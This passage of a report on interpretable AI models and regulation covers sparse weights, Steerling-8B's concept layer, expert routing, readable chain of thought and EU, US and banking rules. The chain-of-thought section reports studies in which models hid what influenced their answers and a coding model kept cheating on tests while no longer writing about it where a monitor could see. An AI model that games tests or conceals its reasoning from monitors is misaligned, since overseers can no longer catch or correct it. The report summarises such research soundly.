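Another test used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model handled 81% of such cases correctly. In those runs, pruning had found a method that worked on the examples but wasn't the one the full model used.

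These results are stronger evidence against the pruning than against the training, since a model may have simple mechanisms even if the pruning describes them wrongly. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gives smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" took around 100 nodes. Still, OpenAI's 16-fold figure comes from the same kind of pruning, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Gao and his co-workers say their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. A pruning method that searched for damaging combinations, as VPD does, might give a fairer comparison.

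*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives better evidence that sparse training helps. The study examines weights one at a time. A language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers check the account on new text. They judged 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. The test is demanding because each account has to hold across all the training text instead of one task. Still, about two-thirds or more of the sparse models' nonzero weights had no satisfactory account.

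### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on concepts that people have named. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020. For example, a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays first estimates features such as bone spurs, then predicts the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and see how the grade changes.

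The model loses any useful information that its list of concepts doesn't cover, which can lower its accuracy. Some designers therefore add a side channel to carry that information. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues describe this as giving up some faithfulness for better performance.

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that it released in February 2026. Most of the evidence about the model comes from Guide Labs, which sells this approach, but the company has published the weights so that others can check its claims.

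Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. Steerling fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of writing strictly from left to right. Just before the output layer, it splits the model's final activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

There are 33,732 labelled concepts and about three times as many that the model finds for itself. The residual is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions. Suppose the model is about to write "goal" in a football report:

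| Part of the activation | Contribution to the score for "goal" |
|---|---|
| Association football | +2.1 |
| Sports journalism | +0.8 |
| Unnamed concepts | +2.4 |
| Residual | +0.7 |
| Total | 6.0 |

These numbers are invented, but anyone could read the real ones like points on a scorecard. Deleting the football term at this stage would lower the score to 3.9. Late in training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, which keeps the list of concepts short enough to inspect.

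Guide Labs made its own list of concepts because no existing list covered everything a language model reads. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and software merged the tags into the final list. A smaller model then labelled the rest of the training text. To check the result, Guide Labs showed people the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. The reviewers saw a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, raters gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people wrote.

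A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is writing. At first this worked poorly, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never activated, however much the researchers strengthened them. After extra training, a combined score for expressing the chosen concept and writing fluently rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. An ordinary prompt naming the concept had scored 1.16 on the earlier version, so there is little evidence yet that the concept layer gives better control than prompting.

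### What Steerling-8B gives up

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that stayed constant as the models scaled. The layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and with the same list of concepts it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

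In the scaling laws for models that write from left to right, loss fell with computing power C as 1/C^0.060 without the concept layer and 1/C^0.070 with it. If these trends held, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others. But Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to their smallest models, in which the concept layer takes up most of the parameters and makes the starting point worse. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about how much the concept layer would hurt performance at frontier scale.

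Guide Labs compared Steerling on standard benchmarks with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table shows average scores in percent for two different sets of tests, one in each column.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
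| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, the six other models average 57.8. Steerling scores about 11% below that, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. After instruction training, Steerling scores about 26% below the average of the five models in the comparison. The 26% gap matters more to a buyer because people mostly use models that have had this training.

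Some of the difference comes from causes other than the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues attribute weak results in mathematics and coding to a shortage of suitable training text. They also found that the model lost general knowledge when they blanked out too much of the text late in the main training run, though a later stage of training recovered much of it. Comparing the model with a second eight-billion-weight model, trained on the same data without the concept layer, would measure the performance lost to the layer much more directly than comparing it with other developers' models.

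### What lies beneath the concept layer

Steerling's readable layer comes after nearly all of its computation. The earlier layers are as dense as those in an ordinary language model, so an inspector can see that the concept "association football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the earlier layers activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

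Suppose a lender used such a model to write assessments, and the dense layers responded to an applicant's postcode by activating a concept called "financial risk". The concept layer would correctly show that financial risk led to the negative assessment, but not that the postcode led to the finding of risk. Steerling has a separate tool that estimates which words in the prompt mattered, but it is a feature attribution method. It does, however, compare each word with a blank that the model has learned to interpret.

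An anonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the stronger objection that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because the concepts' contributions add up to the output and changing one changes the score. But a concept can affect the output and still have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation based on that concept would correctly predict the effect of editing it but leave out the information about gender.

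Their own measurements don't rule this out. Another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that concept promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. The named and unnamed concepts also overlapped more after instruction training, which makes it harder to tell which of them is responsible for an output.

Guide Labs' release announcement for *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a token's score, unnamed concepts 7 and the residual 1, the concept layer's share would be 89%, but named concepts would account for only 11% of the score.

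According to the announcement, removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless kept it because smaller models trained without one lost too much ability. Both findings can be true, since performance on a benchmark may not depend on what the residual carries. An overseer worried about rare behaviour would still want to know what the residual carries.

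The announcement also promises to trace outputs to the training data behind them, but the method in the paper finds training passages that the model represents in a similar way. Madsen and colleagues say that this does not show which passages caused the output.

Some designs don't use human labels. Alex Tamkin and colleagues developed codebook features, which replace a model's activations with a few entries from a learned list. After training, researchers work out what each entry means. This removes the risk that training will force a simple label onto a complicated concept. But Gao and colleagues note in their survey that the published tests used relatively small models and few tasks.

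### Many narrow experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few blocks of neurons, called experts, to run for each token. The experts are usually large, and each tends to handle many unrelated subjects. Designers who want interpretability use far more experts and make them much smaller, hoping that each will specialise.

Monet, which Jungwoo Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separate networks would be impractical, so the model builds each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half. When the researchers switched off experts associated with a subject or a programming language, the model became less capable in that area, with limited damage elsewhere. But the experts are not fully independent, because each half belongs to 512 of them.

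In MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model from Xingyi Yang and colleagues in 2025, the experts together form one very wide layer in which few neurons are active. Its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. In tests on chess and text, MoE-X performed about as well as comparable dense models, and its units were easier to interpret.

These designs suit current chips better than sparse weights do, because each expert is a small dense block. This is why Gao, Rajaram and their co-workers at OpenAI were interested in combining experts with sparse weights. To understand the computation, an inspector who knows the expert's name also needs to know why the router chose that expert and how the attention layers combined the information the expert received.

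### Keeping the reasoning in readable text

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and require only that the model do its difficult reasoning in words, so that a person or another model can read its chain of thought. This is a much weaker constraint than a sparse network or a concept layer, but it adds little overhead when the model already reasons this way.

A language model's written reasoning can be part of its computation as well as a description of it. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Changing one of those results can then change the answer. On an easier problem, the model may compute an answer within its layers, and the written reasoning may have no effect on it.

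Several experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

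Madsen and colleagues argue that this is expected, because ordinary training doesn't tie the written reasons to the computation that produces the answer. If a model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's income, a reviewer can check the income and the argument, but would have to change the applicant's name and run the model again to find out whether the name also affected the recommendation.

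Chains of thought can still expose misconduct. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model often detected plans to cheat on tests when it read a coding model's reasoning. When they trained the coding model to avoid such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Keeping reasoning readable therefore limits how a developer can train a model, because penalizing bad thoughts can remove the evidence that a monitor relies on.

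Developers may also have reasons to build models that don't reason in words. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to reason by feeding its activations back into itself, without turning them into text at each step. Such a model could be more efficient, but a monitor would have no written reasoning to read. OpenAI said in November 2025 that current chains of thought seemed informative about behaviour such as deception, but called full reliance on them "a brittle strategy" that might fail over time.

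### The missing test at frontier scale

None of the experiments with sparse weights, concept layers or narrow experts described here involved a frontier model. The main training run for Steerling-8B took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors. In total, Guide Labs used about a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's sparse models are far smaller. Gao, Rajaram and their colleagues hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, mainly to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger dense models.

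A convincing test would need two frontier-scale models trained on the same data, one with the interpretability constraint and one without. Comparing their abilities would show how much capability the constraint sacrifices. To test whether interpretability helps auditors, the developer could plant the same hidden behaviour in both models and give each to outside auditors for the same length of time. If the auditors did no better with the interpretable model, its readable parts would not justify a loss of capability, however well they scored on the developer's own measures.

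## How regulators could handle the choice

European law requires transparency, human oversight and explanations, but largely leaves firms to decide how to provide them. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify which type of model a lender or a hospital must use, and neither do the main American laws on frontier models. A regulator that wants to influence the choice of model has to go beyond these rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

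The AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, which include credit assessment, law enforcement and many medical devices. Most fall on providers, the companies that develop a system, and some on deployers, such as the bank or hospital that uses it.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system without this ability doesn't automatically break the rule. The Act's preamble goes further in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, which says deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law, but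 it imposes no duties of its own.

According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system should be able to interpret its output, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop the system. An interpretable model could help that person understand the output, but a stop button works equally well on any model.

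Engineers already expect post hoc explanations to count. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for companies, lists explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of Article 13. Regulators can't test that reading until the duties apply, which will be later than the EU first planned. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the dates that now matter for explanations, most of them from Holistic AI's *Article 113*:

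| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Data protection right to an explanation | 25 May 2018 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86, a further right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Articles 13 and 14 for listed uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's current text of *Article 86* covers people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a listed high-risk AI system. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could arguably give that explanation without describing how its model combined the inputs.

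The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself. Austria's social affairs ministry had told consumers that the right would start in August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical force before then.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly provided more time. However, the Act places few requirements on the choice of model.

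### What counts as a meaningful explanation

European data protection law already gives people a stronger right when an automated system, with no real human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 matters only where this older right doesn't apply. It doesn't apply, for example, when a loan officer reads a score but makes up her own mind.

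Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which can make it unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the ruling left open how much the agency has to explain.

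The court answered that question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as bad. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, but the score it showed her suggested very good credit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment sets out what that involves:

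- The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.
- The description must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed list of every step.
- The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it.
- It may be enough to tell her how different facts about her would have changed the result.
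- If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she can see.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought the customer should get the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges of facts that received the same value. A scorecard shows roughly this information. The Court of Justice did not require all of it, so an agency with a complex model can still comply.

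The agency could explain a decision to a customer by rerunning the model with one fact changed and telling her the result. A feature attribution such as a SHAP chart is riskier, because it may not match the procedure the agency "actually applied". The customer can't detect a mismatch herself, and a regulator or court could do so only if it had access to the model and someone who knew how to test it.

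### What frontier laws ask for

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission hasn't yet requested technical standards for these models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The code's transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. Its safety chapter lists transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard, but doesn't require developers to build interpretable models.

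California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. A developer can describe its interpretability research in these documents, but neither law requires such research. The 2026 federal guidance for banks and medical software doesn't prescribe a type of model either.

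### Five possible rules

A regulator could list certain uses, such as sentencing or lending, and allow only interpretable models for them. Garrett and Rudin come close to proposing this for criminal justice, and Babic and colleagues would accept such a rule when a hospital rations scarce treatment. Developers of complex models would lose those markets, and the people being judged would suffer if the interpretable models made more mistakes.

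The nearest thing to such a mandate in banking comes from the United Arab Emirates, whose central bank says that banks must not treat a purchased model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report this in *Managing explanations*, a paper written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, comments that explainability rules, if applied strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

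Firms could obey a mandate in form only. A hospital could submit an additive model with 4,000 curves, like the readmission model described earlier, and nobody would read it. A lender could feed a complex model's score into a five-line scorecard as one of its inputs.

Under a duty to justify complexity, a firm could use a complex model if it showed that the model did enough better than the best interpretable one. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, as Rudin wants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers compare a complex model with simpler models across scenarios with substantially different inputs. They would let a model fall slightly short of a regulator's explainability standard, but only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better". The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic cut-off for extreme situations.

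A lender could evade this duty by choosing a weak challenger, such as a carelessly built logistic regression. But a supervisor with the lender's data could easily catch this, since fitting a good additive model can take only seconds.

The regulator could instead accept any model and set a standard of evidence for post hoc explanations. This is stricter than requiring firms to use an explanation tool, because a firm could meet that requirement with a tool that gave wrong reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe such a requirement in guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which insurers could deploy complex systems if they also used tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits.

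A real standard would have to specify tests, such as the reruns and stability checks described earlier. The CFPB's withdrawn circular was a step toward such a standard, and FinRegLab's results suggest that some tools could pass. But there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A firm could also try ten combinations of tool and settings and submit only the one that passed, so the regulator would need to set the method before seeing the results.

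A regulator could set rules on performance alone, checking accuracy, calibration and error rates for different groups before and after release, but not how the model works. Both London and Ghassemi's team support something like this for medicine. Whoever runs the trials would have to pay for them, and people could be harmed before monitoring detects a problem. A firm can make a poor model look good by choosing a convenient outcome to predict, which is how Epic's sepsis model got a flattering AUC. Lending regulators couldn't rely on performance rules alone without a change in the law, because refused applicants in the EU and the United States have a right to reasons.

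Frontier models need different treatment because nobody has shown how to build one that is interpretable by design, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Governments could instead fund interpretability research or require developers to report what they can and can't explain. Amodei argued in 2025 for light rules that make companies disclose how they use interpretability in safety testing. His company, Anthropic, does a lot of this research, so it would find such a rule easier to comply with than most developers would.

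A developer could easily satisfy a reporting duty with a few attractive examples. Its reports would be more informative if outsiders chose the prompts and the developer had to state how often its researchers could trace how the model reached its answers. The developer could also report how much worse the model performs when researchers replace part of it with a decomposition, and whether auditors found behaviour that someone had planted. These reports would show regulators whether interpretability methods were improving, though they wouldn't make a model safe.

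### A lender with a small gap

Suppose a lender's interpretable model has an AUC of 0.780 and its complex model has an AUC of 0.785. The bell-curve calculation from the Lending Club example, again with 100,000 applicants and 80,000 approvals, gives a rough estimate of the practical effect of that difference.

| | Interpretable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Defaulters approved | 10,310 | 10,180 |
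| Default rate among approved loans | 12.9% | 12.7% |

With the complex model, the lender avoids about 130 defaults and approves 130 more people who would repay. If each default costs $5,000, avoiding them saves $650,000, or about $8 per loan. The interpretable model still achieves 98% of the complex model's improvement over guessing.

A mandate would require the lender to use the interpretable model and give up the $650,000. Performance rules alone would let it use the complex one. A duty to report on frontier models would have no effect, since neither model is a frontier model.

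The effect of a duty to justify depends on what the regulator counts as "better". If any improvement counted, the lender could file a one-page comparison and keep its existing model. Under the stricter wording proposed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it would probably have to use the interpretable model, because a gain of 0.005 is hard to call significant.

The apparent gain in AUC may not be real. If the lender tested both models on 10,000 past loans, including 2,000 defaults, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.006. The gap between them would be less uncertain than if the models had been tested on different borrowers, because a hard sample lowers both scores. But the regulator should still ask for a confidence interval on the gap and for the same comparison on later loans. A lender with millions of loans might show that the gap is real, but it would still have to argue that the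 gap is large enough to matter.

If regulators set a standard of evidence for explanations, the debate would turn to whether refusal letters give the right reasons. If the lender's explanation tool gives the wrong main reason for 1% of its 20,000 refusals, 200 people get a false reason in return for 130 fewer defaults and 130 more good loans. Some regulators would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, but they can't decide without measuring the tool's error rate. Measuring it costs money, and validating the tool every year could use up most of the gain for a small lender.

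For this lender, a strict duty to justify leads to the same model as a mandate. If the complex model had an AUC of 0.830, it would avoid about 1,370 defaults, and a duty to justify would probably allow it, but a mandate would still forbid it. The duty is therefore safer for a regulator that doesn't know in advance how large the performance gaps will be, though it takes more work because someone has to review every comparison.

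### A hospital with a language model

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose language model to read the notes on each emergency patient with pneumonia and recommend whether to admit the patient. The hospital pays to use the model over the internet and can't see its weights.

A mandate for interpretable models would prevent a hospital from using a general-purpose language model for admission decisions, since no such model would qualify. If the mandate covered only those decisions, the hospital could still use one to summarise notes. This exception would create a loophole, because a summary that ends with "low risk, suitable for discharge" is effectively a recommendation.

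The hospital couldn't meet a demanding standard for explanations either. The model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give banks the same warning. They add that firms may never learn how a purchased language model was trained. Only the developer could examine the model's internals. But the hospital can change the notes and run the model again. If deleting the word "asthma" makes the model more likely to recommend admission, it may have learned the same dangerous pattern as the neural network of the 1990s.

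Performance rules fit the hospital better. The hospital could compare the model's recommendations with past patients' outcomes, then run a trial. But the results could become outdated if the developer changed the model, so the hospital would need a fixed version or a new test after every update. Requiring the developer to report its own safety research would help only indirectly, since the developer is unlikely to have studied pneumonia admissions.

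The hospital could also split the task. The language model would only do the part that needs it, reading the notes and extracting a fixed list of facts, such as the patient's age and temperature and whether they seem confused. An interpretable model, such as a scorecard, would then calculate the patient's risk from those facts. A doctor could read that calculation, see how many points asthma contributes, and correct the scorecard if asthma lowers the predicted risk.

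The extraction remains opaque, but people can check its results. The hospital can require the model to quote the sentence behind each fact, which a doctor can read in seconds. The hospital can also have staff extract the same facts from a few hundred records by hand and compare. Quotations mainly reveal facts the model invented or misread, while the comparison also reveals facts the model missed.

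Small errors add up, though. If the card uses ten facts and the language model gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, about 18% of patients will have at least one wrong fact. With five facts, about 10% will.

A readable second stage lets people work out which of these errors matter. Suppose the hospital admits anyone with at least four points, and no fact is worth more than two. A patient with three points could cross the line because of a single missed fact, so a nurse should check the items the model marked as absent. For a patient with nine points, no single error would change the decision. Nobody could draw up a similar list of items to check if a language model made the recommendation directly.

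The arrangement can still hide what influenced a finding. If a note mentions that a patient is homeless, the language model might be more likely to record confusion. The card would correctly show that confusion added a point, but not that the mention of homelessness had affected the finding. The hospital can check for this by removing the mention and extracting the facts again. Steerling's concept layer has the same weakness.

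The card also leaves out everything in the notes that isn't on its list, which may make it less accurate than the language model alone. To find out, the hospital would have to test both on the same patients. Under a duty to justify, the split arrangement would be the natural benchmark for the language model to beat. It is a stronger benchmark than an old scorecard that uses only the facts already in the hospital's database, so a regulator should name it in the rule. Otherwise hospitals could claim that no interpretable alternative exists for text.

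### Who would define "interpretable"

Four of these rules need a definition of "interpretable" or "explained", and regulators don't yet share one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how well people can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how well they can understand the reasons for an output. They note that NIST, the American standards agency, defines the terms almost the other way round. They also treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor deciding whether a model is explainable may answer "yes, to a certain extent", but a mandate requires a yes or a no.

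A regulator could list approved model types. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name decision trees and generalized additive models as inherently interpretable, but either kind can be too large for anyone to read. The regulator could also set limits, such as allowing at most 20 inputs, requiring each to have a plain meaning, and barring any that is the output of a complex model. These limits are easy to check but somewhat arbitrary, and the right number of inputs for a judge may be wrong for a bank's specialists.

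The regulator could instead test whether people can use the model as intended. It might plant an error like the asthma term in several copies of a model and ask validators to find it within a day. The model would qualify if most validators succeeded. This test would be harder to evade than a list, because a firm couldn't pass it just by choosing the right type of model. But it would cost more, and the results would depend on who took part. Given the apartment experiments, a model that passes with validators shouldn't automatically count as interpretable for customers.

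In the EU, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC will supply much of the detail. A company that follows one of their official standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Whoever writes the transparency standard will therefore strongly influence whether a SHAP chart is enough. The European Parliament reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

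### Whether supervisors could check

The EU gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for amending the AI Act. Financial supervisors are better established, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say they also need to train staff to understand what firms submit, which is "no trivial task" because even an inherently interpretable model can be hard to follow. They also cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Supervisors can't get a full explanation from such firms.

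The five rules require different amounts of expertise. A supervisor needs little to check a model against a list of approved types, although writing a good list takes a lot. To enforce a duty to justify, the supervisor needs the firm's data and a few analysts with the ordinary statistical skills to fit an additive model and compare results. Performance rules require similar skills and years of reliable outcome records. A standard for post hoc explanations requires people who know how each method fails, and for frontier models there may be few such people outside the companies that build them.

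Existing guidance makes the shortage worse because it calls for the closest checks on complex models in important uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that this makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it. A supervisor with a small team could charge the lender for an independent review of the 0.785 model and require no such review for the 0.780 one. The lender would then apply to use the complex model only if it expected the extra accuracy to be worth more than the fee, so the supervisor would have fewer complex models to check.
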